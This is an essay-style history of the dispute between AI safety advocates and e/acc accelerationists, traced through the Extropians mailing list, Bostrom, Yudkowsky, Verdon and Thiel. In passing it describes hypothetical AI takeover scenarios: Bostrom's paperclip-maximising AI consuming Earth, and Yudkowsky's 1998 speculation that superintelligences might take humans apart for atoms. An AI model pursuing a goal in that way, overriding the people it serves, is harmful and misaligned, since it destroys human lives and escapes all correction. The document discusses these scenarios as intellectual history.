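# Rival claims to the transhumanist inheritance in the dispute between AI safety advocates and accelerationists

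## The two sides and the movement they both descend from

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and fixed intelligence. It became an organised movement in California around 1990, and much of its early argument took place on the Extropians email list. Two camps now opposed over artificial intelligence have roots there. Safety advocates hold that advanced AI may cause an existential catastrophe, and they want governments and companies to slow, constrain or stop its development until someone can make it safe. Accelerationists want AI and other technology to arrive as fast as possible, with little regulation. Leading figures on each side say they are continuing the transhumanist project and that the other side has abandoned it.

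### The vocabulary of the movement

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and one of the movement's organisers, traces it in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) to the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in 1957 for the belief that humanity as a whole could transcend itself. Transhumanists want not only to restore lost abilities, as a doctor treating dementia tries to do, but also to enhance healthy people, for example with a drug that gives them a better memory than nature provided. Bostrom adds that transhumanism does not depend on the more exotic technologies, since memory drugs, prosthetics and genetic tests on embryos are enough to begin with.

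A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. The standard example is an upload. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, combine that network with computational models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. If it worked, the person's memory and personality would continue as software, possibly at many times the speed of the original. The word also covers beings with no human past, such as an AI system built from scratch, and much of the present dispute is about whether people should welcome both kinds equally.

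The Singularity is the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to predict. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic illustration in 1965. In his example, a machine surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It can therefore design a better machine, which can design a better one still, and human intelligence soon falls far behind. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

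An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A plague that killed half the world's people would not qualify if civilisation recovered. In Bostrom's best-known example of an existential risk, as the journalist Tom Ough retells it in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), somebody gives a powerful, self-improving AI system the task of raising a paperclip factory's output, and it ends by turning first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip plants. In Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account of a recent debate among old Extropians, two other veterans of their mailing list each say they may have thought of the paperclips first. Bostrom was writing about existential risks by 2001, and from the start he described them as things that could interrupt humanity's ascent to a transhuman future.

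Extropianism is the optimistic and largely libertarian strain of transhumanism that the philosopher Max More set out from the late 1980s. The name "extropy" is a play on "entropy". More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, a mailing-list circular, advertised the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, as covering smart drugs, artificial wombs and molecular computers alongside competing currencies and how to abolish income tax. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, described the Extropians to British newspaper readers as people who wanted to live for ever and to privatise the oceans.

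### The Extropians list

Before the Extropians, Bostrom recalls, enthusiasts for life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), space colonies and futurism mostly kept to separate groups. Max More and a co-editor who wrote as Tom Morrow brought many of them together. They published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The email list, which started in 1991, gave many people their first contact with transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. Giulio Prisco, who joined in those years, writes in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that the regular subjects were cryonics, life extension, space, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, uploading, and cryptography and its politics.

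Seven participants matter most for what came afterwards. More ran the Institute and later headed a cryonics organisation. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer, wrote manifestos on transhumanist art and was the Institute's president by 2005. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Bostrom found the list in 1996 as a graduate student in London, as Khatchadourian reported in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). Robin Hanson is an economist who often asks what people's predictions imply for growth rates. Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the early encryption program PGP, became the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught young man who had left high school, then enthusiastically promoted superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

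A thread from September 1998 gives a fair idea of the level of argument. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's Singularity for about two weeks, and Vinge replied. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. When asked for odds, he ranked a very sudden takeoff as most likely. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

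Hanson disagreed with those on the list who expected faster processors to mean faster progress. He argued that human progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had sped up enormously over the last century without much effect on growth. Even if total computing power did drive progress, he thought it would produce a doubling perhaps every two years. That is much faster than the world economy, which according to Bostrom doubles about every fifteen years, but Hanson doubted that it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney addressed a different worry, that humans could no more understand posthumans than insects can understand people. He pointed out that insects predict people quite well in the ways that matter to insects, since butterflies flee from people and lice thrive on them. Humans might likewise foresee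 a few simple things about posthumans.

Hanson also disagreed with Yudkowsky, who expected AI to advance through a few big breakthroughs, while Hanson expected a long accumulation of small insights. They never settled the question, and fifteen years later their arguments filled a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, who went through the archive for *A double feature on the Extropians*, was constantly surprised by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk the list had already covered in 1996.

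The evidence about this list is limited. The early list had a policy of near-secrecy about its archives, and Finney wrote in 2006 that much of the discussion was lost as a result. The surviving archive that Prisco describes begins in 1996, so the sources for the first five years are the magazine and people's memories. A person's name in the archive shows that they took part but does not establish that they shared the list's beliefs. Bostrom remembers the list as a hangout that also drew people who liked the conversation but "were not necessarily joiners".

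### Two lines of descent

The line from the list to the safety advocates runs through people and the organisations they founded:

- 1998: Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association, as a more academic home for transhumanists of all political views. (Khatchadourian's account implies 1997; Bostrom himself gives early 1998.)
- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later takes the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
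- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to the university from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Sandberg is one of the first hires. Eric Drexler, the pioneer of nanotechnology and another Extropian, follows, and Hanson becomes a research associate.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller that carries the worry about AI to Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman.
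- 2024: the Oxford institute closes on 16 April, after years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty.

By then the institute's influence had spread well beyond transhumanist circles. Ough credits Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time there, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method, now standard, trains language models on people's judgements of their answers.

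The other line is shorter and has a hole in the middle:

- 2006: the board of the Extropy Institute closes it and declares its mission essentially complete.
- May 2022: four pseudonymous writers, among them "Beff Jezos", publish a newsletter on effective accelerationism, or e/acc.
- 2023: the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan add "e/acc" to their online profiles, and in October Andreessen publishes his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
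- December 2023: *Forbes* identifies Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

The first two dates are sixteen years apart, and no organisation connects them as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes do on the other side. E/acc also has other ancestors. Its name plays on effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with limited money and time, and on accelerationism, an older school of thought about capitalism and technology that most people associate with the philosopher Nick Land. The founders may still be right to claim the Extropian legacy, but they have to base that claim on shared ideas.

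### The camps today

Safety advocates agree that the stakes are very large, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky, who changed his mind about superintelligence long ago, now believes that anyone who builds it with present methods will kill everyone. He wants a treaty that the United States and China would enforce by bombing rogue data centres if necessary. Others would accept continued development under strict testing and rules, and they work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

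Many people who work on AI safety have no tie to transhumanism. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, came to worry about AI through their own work in the field. Even at Bostrom's institute, one early researcher, Toby Ord, came to the subject through moral philosophy and the question of how much the rich owe to the distant poor. The charge of betraying transhumanism can therefore apply only to safety advocates who ever embraced it.

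Accelerationists see faster technological progress as the answer to poverty, war and disease, and they tend to be libertarians. E/acc is their most vocal wing. Its supporters regard artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work that people do) as the way to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. They generally consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible. Even if they are wrong, they say, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain the danger better than a central regulator could. They call an opponent a "decel", short for decelerationist.

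The old Extropians ended up on different sides. When More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online in January 2026 to debate the future of AI, More emphasized the risks of not building it. Vita-More told the others, "We're not aligned," according to Mindplex, after remarking that they had all known one another for decades.

### What it can mean to inherit a movement

Calling either camp the heir of the Extropians can mean three things. The first is continuity of people, where the same individuals, or those they taught and hired, carry on in the new group. Careers and membership lists settle most questions of this kind. The second is continuity of doctrine, where the new group shares the old one's beliefs, for example about free markets or who should decide which technologies go ahead. One can check this by comparing texts. The third is continuity of purpose, where the new group pursues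 the same end, even if it has changed its mind about the means. This is the hardest to check, because one first has to decide what the old movement's doctrines were meant to achieve, and its members did not all want the same thing.

Under More's leadership, his own organisation changed a central part of its politics while keeping the same goals. One of the original Extropian principles was "spontaneous order". The sociologist James Hughes, in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, traces it to Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand and sums it up as the belief that an anarchic market creates order while the state destroys it. In March 1997 More was still advertising articles on how spontaneous order could help people handle accelerating change. The 1998 version of the principles replaced it as a separate principle with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control but allows many kinds of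 institution, including bureaucratic ones, as long as people are free to leave. More still put greater intelligence and an indefinite lifespan at the top.

The Oxford institute is a harder case. Its people clearly came from the earlier movement, but most of the doctrine did not carry over, since a university research group with a European Union grant doesn't fit the principle of spontaneous order. Whether the purpose carried over is less clear. In its first years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and it wrote an influential paper on what uploading a brain would require. In the early 2010s it largely wound down the enhancement work and turned to AI. This could mean that a transhumanist institute was losing interest in transhumanism, or that the same people were going after the biggest obstacle to a posthuman future. The membership list can't settle which reading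 is right, and it is even less useful for judging e/acc, whose founders appeared long after the Extropy Institute had closed.

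## The accelerationist claim to continue the Extropian project

The Extropians were optimists on principle. They expected unlimited growth, trusted markets more than planners, hoped to settle space, and saw no reason a mind had to run on living tissue. The strongest version of the accelerationist claim is that e/acc is the movement that now defends these views. On this account, the heir is whoever carries on the programme, so it matters little that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were on the Extropian mailing list and Verdon was not.

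### Who makes the claim

Longtime Extropians have made the claim more plainly than the founders of e/acc have. Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an Extropian since the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gives him "similar vibes" to Extropianism. He had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none, but he did not adopt it. He wrote that e/acc was mostly about AI at the time, but was really about everything the Extropian mailing list used to discuss, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, uploading, cryptocurrency and space.

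Prisco's testimony is about a mood. He also follows the Italian futurists, who loved trains as symbols of accelerating progress, and cosmism, a philosophy of human expansion into the universe. He guesses that e/acc is a new instance of a spirit common to all these movements. On that evidence, e/acc is as much an heir of the futurists as of the Extropians.

Max More discussed e/acc in an essay for the Biostasis Technologies blog on 29 October 2024. In his summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he says that he examined e/acc's "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and its debts to several writers on the Singularity. He found errors in e/acc but judged it "more right than wrong". More wrote the Extropian principles, so his recognition of these roots carries more weight than anyone else's. But the lack of acknowledgement complicates the claim that e/acc continues the Extropian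 project, because a founder who never mentions a predecessor may have hidden the debt, forgotten it, or found the same ideas elsewhere.

More also wrongly cites the economics writer Noah Smith as noticing the "extropian enthusiasm" of e/acc. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, Smith used the phrase to describe Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which he welcomed as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s.

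Verdon described a different origin for his movement. When he announced it in May 2022, writing as Beff Jezos, he called it a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had started it to counter the pessimism about technology spreading online with an equally contagious optimism. In the nearly three hours of conversation recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he discusses effective altruism but does not mention the Extropians.

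The remaining possible link is the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, which could come from the older movement or from physics. The adjective has a history in that movement, and More himself uses it in the title of his newsletter, "Extropic Thoughts". But Verdon told Fridman that he and his colleagues had grown dissatisfied with quantum computing, where engineers must constantly pump noise out of the machine to keep its delicate states intact. They left to build computers that would use thermodynamics to do machine learning as a physical process. People in that business could naturally choose "Extropic" as a pun on "entropic" without having read More.

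Verdon tells this story entirely in terms of physics and does not explain the name Extropic. He may have explained it elsewhere, since S³'s *S3-41 Extropic CEO Guillaume Verdon* includes a chapter headed "Why Extropic?". His 2025 speaker biography for the RAISE Summit described e/acc as a "techno-progressive movement", also without the older label. The company's name makes it likely that he had come across the Extropian vocabulary, but it is weak evidence of anything more.

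So the present evidence does not support a continuity of people between the Extropians and e/acc. Prisco and More recognised e/acc after it existed, but they did not start it or train the people who did. Verdon's co-founder, who posts as Bayeslord, was still anonymous when Verdon spoke to Fridman. An old Extropian could conceivably be behind the account, but nobody has offered a reason to think so.

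### From thermodynamics to free markets

The founders set out their beliefs most fully in July 2022, in a list of short points titled *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Verdon later described it as an experiment in applying thermodynamics to the world around him. Read in order, the points form an argument that starts with the origin of life and ends with a case against regulating AI.

The argument begins with the physicist Jeremy England, who proposes that under a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, matter can rearrange itself so that it absorbs more energy and sheds more heat. He calls this dissipative adaptation. The founders combine it with a result from statistical physics, the Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation theorem, and conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to entropy.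 Living things do this well. Verdon told Fridman that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass.

From there the founders build upwards:

- Many organisms burn energy faster than one, so the universe favours matter that copies itself. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
- Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it lets an organism notice patterns that lead to resources. The founders suppose that consciousness appears once such a system is large enough and has enough layers.
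- Organisms combine into "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources inside the larger organism of civilisation. Capitalism sends resources to the ones that are useful to the whole, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. In a footnote the founders connect this idea with Nick Land.

The founders base the political part of their argument on a theorem from genetics, Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they take to say that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. For example, suppose half of a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three, for an average of two. If offspring take after their parents, three quarters of the next generation will leave three offspring each, and the average will rise to 2.5. If everyone had left two offspring,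 the average would have stayed at two. The founders infer that a society needs variety in its companies, technologies and ways of doing things, and that regulation slows improvement by making people more alike.

They add several reasons why planners fail. A regulator works from a simplified model of a chaotic system, and information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. Even a state that watched everything would have to simplify what it saw enough for a person to understand. Central control is also fragile, because anyone who corrupts the people at the top can corrupt the whole system. Verdon explained this point to Fridman with an example from quantum computing, where engineers spread each piece of information across many components so that a fault in one can't destroy it.

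The founders conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. In practice, this means letting people discover through the market what a new technology is good for. It also means expanding beyond the solar system, because most of the free energy is outside it, and moving intelligence to a non-biological medium so that it can travel that far.

The physics does not support all this. The fluctuation theorem compares a process with its reverse, and the forward version becomes exponentially more likely as it produces more entropy. That helps explain why a smashed cup never reassembles itself, but it gives no way to rank possible future civilisations. A wildfire also converts free energy to entropy quickly. Fisher's theorem has a similar limit because his measure of fitness counts descendants. A population of viruses can become fitter in this sense while everyone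 else becomes worse off.

Even if the physics were right, it would not establish what anyone should want. A reader made this point under the post with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe evidently wants her nutrients back in the soil. Max More also criticised the injunction to follow the will of the universe. It is also unclear why a law of nature should need a movement. Verdon replies that the law is statistical, so particular societies can still stagnate, and that beliefs about the future are partly self-fulfilling. This is reasonable, but it concedes that people have a choice, so they need some reason to choose growth.

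Verdon told Fridman that consciousness is precious, that civilisation must "grow or die", and that people today owe something to the larger number who could live in a bigger civilisation. These reasons are ordinary value judgements that someone could hold without appealing to thermodynamics.

### Shared beliefs and a shared source

Apart from the physics, most of the argument would have been familiar to readers of the Extropians list in 1996. Verdon wants competition among currencies, which *Extropy* also promoted. He defends pseudonyms and objects to governments registering powerful computer chips, much as the list's cryptographers distrusted state control of encryption. In a side note, the founders say they are excited about "network states", communities with their own rules that would compete for members and capital. These resemble the open society described in More's 1998 principles,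 which people would be free to leave.

On planning, e/acc is closer to the older Extropian principle of spontaneous order. Verdon is less absolute in conversation than the notes suggest. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that he expects independent auditors to appear because customers will want proof that products are reliable. He also said that the best balance between central and dispersed control lies in the middle, and that e/acc pushes hard in one direction because the mainstream of Silicon Valley was pushing in the other. The New Atlantis reported that Bayeslord has likewise insisted that e/acc supports work on alignment, which he prefers to call reliability engineering.

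Control remains central to Verdon's public arguments. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, which Andreessen's firm a16z posted in April 2026, he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the danger of concentrated power, and who benefits from open source. Buterin had earlier proposed his own version of accelerationism, d/acc, which Verdon regards as an attempt at a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety.

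The two movements do not agree on everything. More defined extropy by several qualities, among them intelligence, order and vitality. Verdon wants a single measure of progress, energy, because he thinks that people can't easily game it. Effective altruists, as he describes them, try to maximise good feelings, which one could do by scrolling through short videos forever. (Energy use doesn't look so hard to game either, since a civilisation could simply waste more of it.)

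Verdon is also more skeptical about the Singularity than many on the list were. He expects "one big exponential" with no sudden break. After nearly a decade of applying AI to the engineering of matter, he thinks machines that assemble things at the nanoscale will be much harder to build than others suppose. His view is closer to the one Robin Hanson took in the 1998 thread than to Yudkowsky's.

The two movements still share a lot of doctrine. This could be because one descends from the other or because both borrowed from the same books, and Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* makes the second explanation quite plausible. He published it on 16 October 2023. It has 5,200 words in 15 parts, broken into short lines like a poem, and Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe". Andreessen writes that growth is progress, that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, and that AI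 is a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", in a passage that Poe quotes with distaste in *Marc Andreessen*. The enemies he names include sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, and trust and safety, the technology industry's term for preventing harm on its platforms.

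Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints". One is Beff Jezos, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) notes, which ties the manifesto to e/acc. Another is Friedrich Hayek, the economist to whom James Hughes traced the Extropians' idea of spontaneous order. But Verdon and Andreessen could have taken their distrust of planners directly from Hayek, or from the many American libertarians who admire him, without reading *Extropy*.

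Hayek is an odd authority for technologists to invoke. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) points out that Hayek fiercely criticised what he called the religion of the engineers, and that Andreessen has written something like its creed.

The Extropians were open about their politics, whereas Andreessen says techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one. The journalist David Meyer (2023) found this implausible because the direction of a society's progress is a political matter.

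Smith's response to the manifesto also shows that someone can share its enthusiasm without its libertarian economics. He endorsed it but objected that some of Andreessen's supposed enemies, including the state and bureaucracy, are needed for faster innovation. He argues that government money helped create the internet and the Covid vaccines, and that generative AI and the transistor came out of the laboratories of big monopolies.

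Comparing the texts therefore shows continuity of doctrine between the Extropians and e/acc, but not how the doctrine reached e/acc. The evidence for that is little more than More's judgement and a suggestive company name.

### The quarrel with transhumanism

A passage in the founding notes seems to refute the claim. The founders write that e/acc differs from transhumanism because it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them, including Beff, call themselves "post-humanists". They consider it anthropocentric to treat transhumanism as the only moral path forward, and predict that people will one day see this view as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They argue that humans would never have appeared if every ancestral species had feared new branches of the evolutionary tree.

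The contrast misdescribes transhumanism. An uploaded mind is no longer biological, and uploading was a regular subject on the Extropians list decades before e/acc. In his summary, More mentions errors in how e/acc contrasts itself with transhumanism, and this is presumably one of them. Prisco quoted the same passage and mostly agreed with it. He saw no threat in it to his Extropianism, though he insisted that human beings should still expand into the solar system this century. He has since come to prefer the word "Extropian" to "transhumanist", as he explains in Turing Church, but he remains committed to improving the human condition.

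The founders object to focusing "strictly" on transhumanism as the "only" moral path, not to transhumanism itself, so human enhancement still has a place in the future they envision. Verdon told Fridman that people will most likely augment themselves with AI, and that AI systems with no tie to biology will exist alongside them. He compared the relationship to the one between companies, which are already larger and more capable than any individual and which trade keeps roughly in line. He expects the market to select for useful AI, much as people bred wolves into dogs.

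The founders of e/acc drop the priority that transhumanism gives to the human being. A transhumanist typically asks how a person could live longer or think better, while the founders ask how to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe. An upload, if it works, preserves a particular person, which an AI system built from scratch does not. The founders, who write of "transducing" the light of consciousness to non-biological substrates, would accept either kind of mind, provided that it is conscious. They think it will be, because unconscious intelligence would lose out in competition.

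Reason quotes Verdon, as Beff Jezos, telling rivals that they claim to be building a god in the human image, while e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He told Fridman that the talk of gods is partly a joke, and that keeping people unsure whether e/acc is serious is part of its appeal. Not all accelerationists share his post-humanism. Andreessen promises that "our" descendants will live in the stars, and Smith explicitly calls his own techno-optimism a form of humanism, because he wants people to have more choices.

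### What Verdon wants from longer lives

The clearest break with the Extropians concerns death. Max More put an indefinite lifespan near the top of his principles. When Fridman asked Verdon whether he would want to be immortal, Verdon said no: "I am for death." He argued that a system needs youth and disruption to keep adapting, and that an immortal king or a permanent corporate monopoly would be a problem.

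Verdon did say that people should probably live longer and that they should strive for bigger brains. He argued that the world has become more complicated and that a longer period of flexible learning would help people understand it. An Extropian might welcome the result, but Verdon values a longer life because it makes people more useful to a growing civilisation, whereas More saw it as one of the purposes of growth.

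E/acc's list of goals also omits ending ageing. In an early post that Fridman read out, the founders name four aims for civilisation, which are to harness more energy, to increase human flourishing through population and economic growth, to create artificial general intelligence, and to develop transport between planets and stars. More seems to have noticed this omission, since his 2024 essay outlines "long/acc", a longevity accelerationism of his own. Verdon says that he welcomes such variants and that e/acc is only a thin framework for others to modify. More can therefore stay in the movement while adding back the old goal that its founders left out.

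How far e/acc continues the Extropians' purpose depends on which of their hopes was most basic. If they mainly wanted intelligence to grow and spread through the universe, Verdon wants the same thing, but so do many of his opponents. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written by a critic of both movements, places accelerationism and effective altruism very close together ideologically because their visions of the future are "more or less identical". That shared vision can't show that one camp is more faithful to the Extropians than the other. If the Extropians mainly wanted longer and larger lives for themselves and the people they knew, as their interest in cryonics suggests, then e/acc keeps many of their methods but gives that goal less priority.

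## The charge that safety advocates abandoned transhumanism

Accelerationists claim the Extropian inheritance for themselves and say that the safety advocates who once held it gave it up. The investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel made this charge most clearly in a January 2023 speech at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. Thiel had given early money to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, so he was partly describing people he used to fund.

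### Thiel's evidence

Thiel was the first speaker of the Union's bicentennial year, according to WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning*, and he spoke mainly about the lack of scientific and technological progress. About twenty minutes in, he turned to AI, in a passage a blogger transcribed for *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). Thiel recalled that around 2003 people were still hopeful about AI. They thought a machine as smart as a human might be dangerous and would take hard work to make friendly, but they wanted it built. He remembered the Singularity Institute as pushing for faster progress with a little care.

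When Thiel reconnected with people from that circle in about 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He said the group had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", and he sensed that it had shifted "from transhumanism to Luddite". The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Thiel used the word for people who want to slow technology down because they think it is bad on balance.

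Thiel took an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky as confirmation of his suspicion. In the post, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". Thiel read out the summary, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard", and that since survival was unattainable, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

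Thiel's other piece of evidence was a 2019 paper by Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make civilisation very easy to destroy. Bostrom discusses several ways to stabilise such a world, including limits on technology, extremely effective policing and global governance. Thiel thought a world government with those powers might be worse than the disasters it was meant to prevent.

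Thiel had already given a version of the speech at Stanford in November 2022, as the pseudonymous blogger agoat4zazzie noted in *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*. At Stanford he added that the danger had been deep in the logic of the AI programme for decades, because nobody could ever know that a superhuman AI was aligned, and that people had avoided the problem for about twenty years. If he is right, the early optimists made the mistake and those who later became frightened were correcting it, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of betrayal.

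Some of the people Thiel was describing replied that he had not engaged with their reasons. In a LessWrong discussion, *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, one reader complained that he had offered no direct argument against AI risk and had grossly misquoted Bostrom's paper. Another sided with Thiel and called the community's alarm excessive. A researcher on existential risk addressed the political side in *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023). With that title, the researcher conceded part of Thiel's point, since the Extropians had been mostly libertarian.

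Thiel later sounded less sure of his position. On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, he said that the frightening story about AI was the more compelling one and that effective altruists were winning the arguments.

### What "decel" means

Accelerationists shorten the accusation to one word, "decel". The term grew out of the habits of Twitter, where accelerationists had already sorted themselves into camps such as "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional"), as Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* records. E/acc joined these camps in mid-2022, and its supporters needed a name for their opponents.

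The word "decel" soon spread beyond AI. The economics writer Noah Smith used it in *Don't be a decel*, with vaccines as an example, the week Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won the Nobel Prize for the work behind the mRNA vaccines. Smith thought most decels wouldn't recognise themselves in the description, but that their attitudes still slowed progress.

Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defined a decel more narrowly, as someone who believes that AI and other technologies are developing so fast that they are likely to cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow them down. Its example came from a November 2023 TechCrunch article. The article described Elon Musk and the other signatories of an open letter that year, which called for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, as decels, but added that decels still favoured building new AI.

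A person can be a decel in the dictionary's sense because of a belief about danger, or in Smith's sense because of the effects of an attitude. A convinced transhumanist could be one in either sense. The word describes what someone wants to do about the speed of technology, not what future they hope for, so calling Yudkowsky a decel doesn't establish that he abandoned transhumanism.

There is a better argument behind the insult, and it concerns what happens to a pause once governments are in charge of it. In *The Enemies of Progress*, an essay that does not use the word "decel", the author compares those who would slow AI with the campaigners against nuclear power. They promised that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which an act of 1974 established, would provide sensible guardrails, and on his account the United States got a de facto ban on nuclear energy for fifty years. He calls people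 who want to slow or stop AI research a "dangerous fringe". (A reader pointed out that this fringe includes many of the pioneers of AI.)

The comparison is a serious challenge to any transhumanist who supports a temporary halt. Regulators rarely get credit for accidents that didn't happen and are blamed for those that did, so they have a lasting reason to keep saying no. But this is a prediction about institutions. It could show that safety advocates are imprudent transhumanists, but not that they have abandoned transhumanism, which has to be judged by what they wrote.

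### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky is the best test case, because he left a long written record and Thiel named him. On 18 November 1996, aged seventeen, he told the Extropians list about two new web pages, one of which was the essay "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that the essay was meant to emphasize how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be, and hence how futile it was to discuss life after the Singularity. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity "as fast as possible!"

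The other page was a guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day. Its main idea, which he called Algernon's Law, was that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be a net disadvantage in evolutionary terms, since otherwise it would presumably have evolved already. Anyone trying to enhance the mind therefore has to look for improvements with drawbacks and decide whether to accept them. At this stage he was interested in both new kinds of mind and better human ones.

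Less than two years later, Yudkowsky thought he had got large parts of the first essay wrong. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he told the list that he had been sure the "Powers", the superintelligent beings to come, would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it.

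He wanted to go ahead anyway. All earlier generations had died, he wrote, and in a billion years humanity would certainly be dead too. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. Some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so he saw no reason to delay. He said his dedication to the Singularity would be much the same whether he put the various possibilities at 0% or at 90%.

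This post is awkward for both sides of the current dispute. It shows that Yudkowsky had considered the possibility that superintelligence would cause human extinction as early as 1998, when he was still effectively an accelerationist. Recognizing the possibility was not enough to make him cautious.

It also shows which transhumanist hopes he had already put aside. As a boy he had wanted to walk as an upload through his favourite fictional worlds, build his own planet, make his mind faster and free from pain, and explore the galaxy with "effective immortality". Most readers of the list would have shared these wishes. By 1998 he was telling them that people must give up such small childhood dreams for a greater one. So he was asking Extropians to treat their own survival as optional at the time when he was keenest on speed.

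### Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute was also in a hurry when it began. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the technologies, efforts and resources needed to reach the Singularity, and proposed an institution to do the work. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he predicted that the last years before the Singularity would be "a madhouse", with a personal AI on every computer and programmers openly discussing how to bring the Singularity about. These documents support Thiel's memory of an organisation that wanted faster progress.

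It describes 2000 better than 2003, though. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) reopened the question of whether a mind of human level or above would be benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, which he had once regarded as closed. He described the design features that a benevolent AI would need, and analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a person's and how far its designers could choose those differences. Designers who can choose them can also choose badly, and the AI's intelligence will not correct their mistakes.

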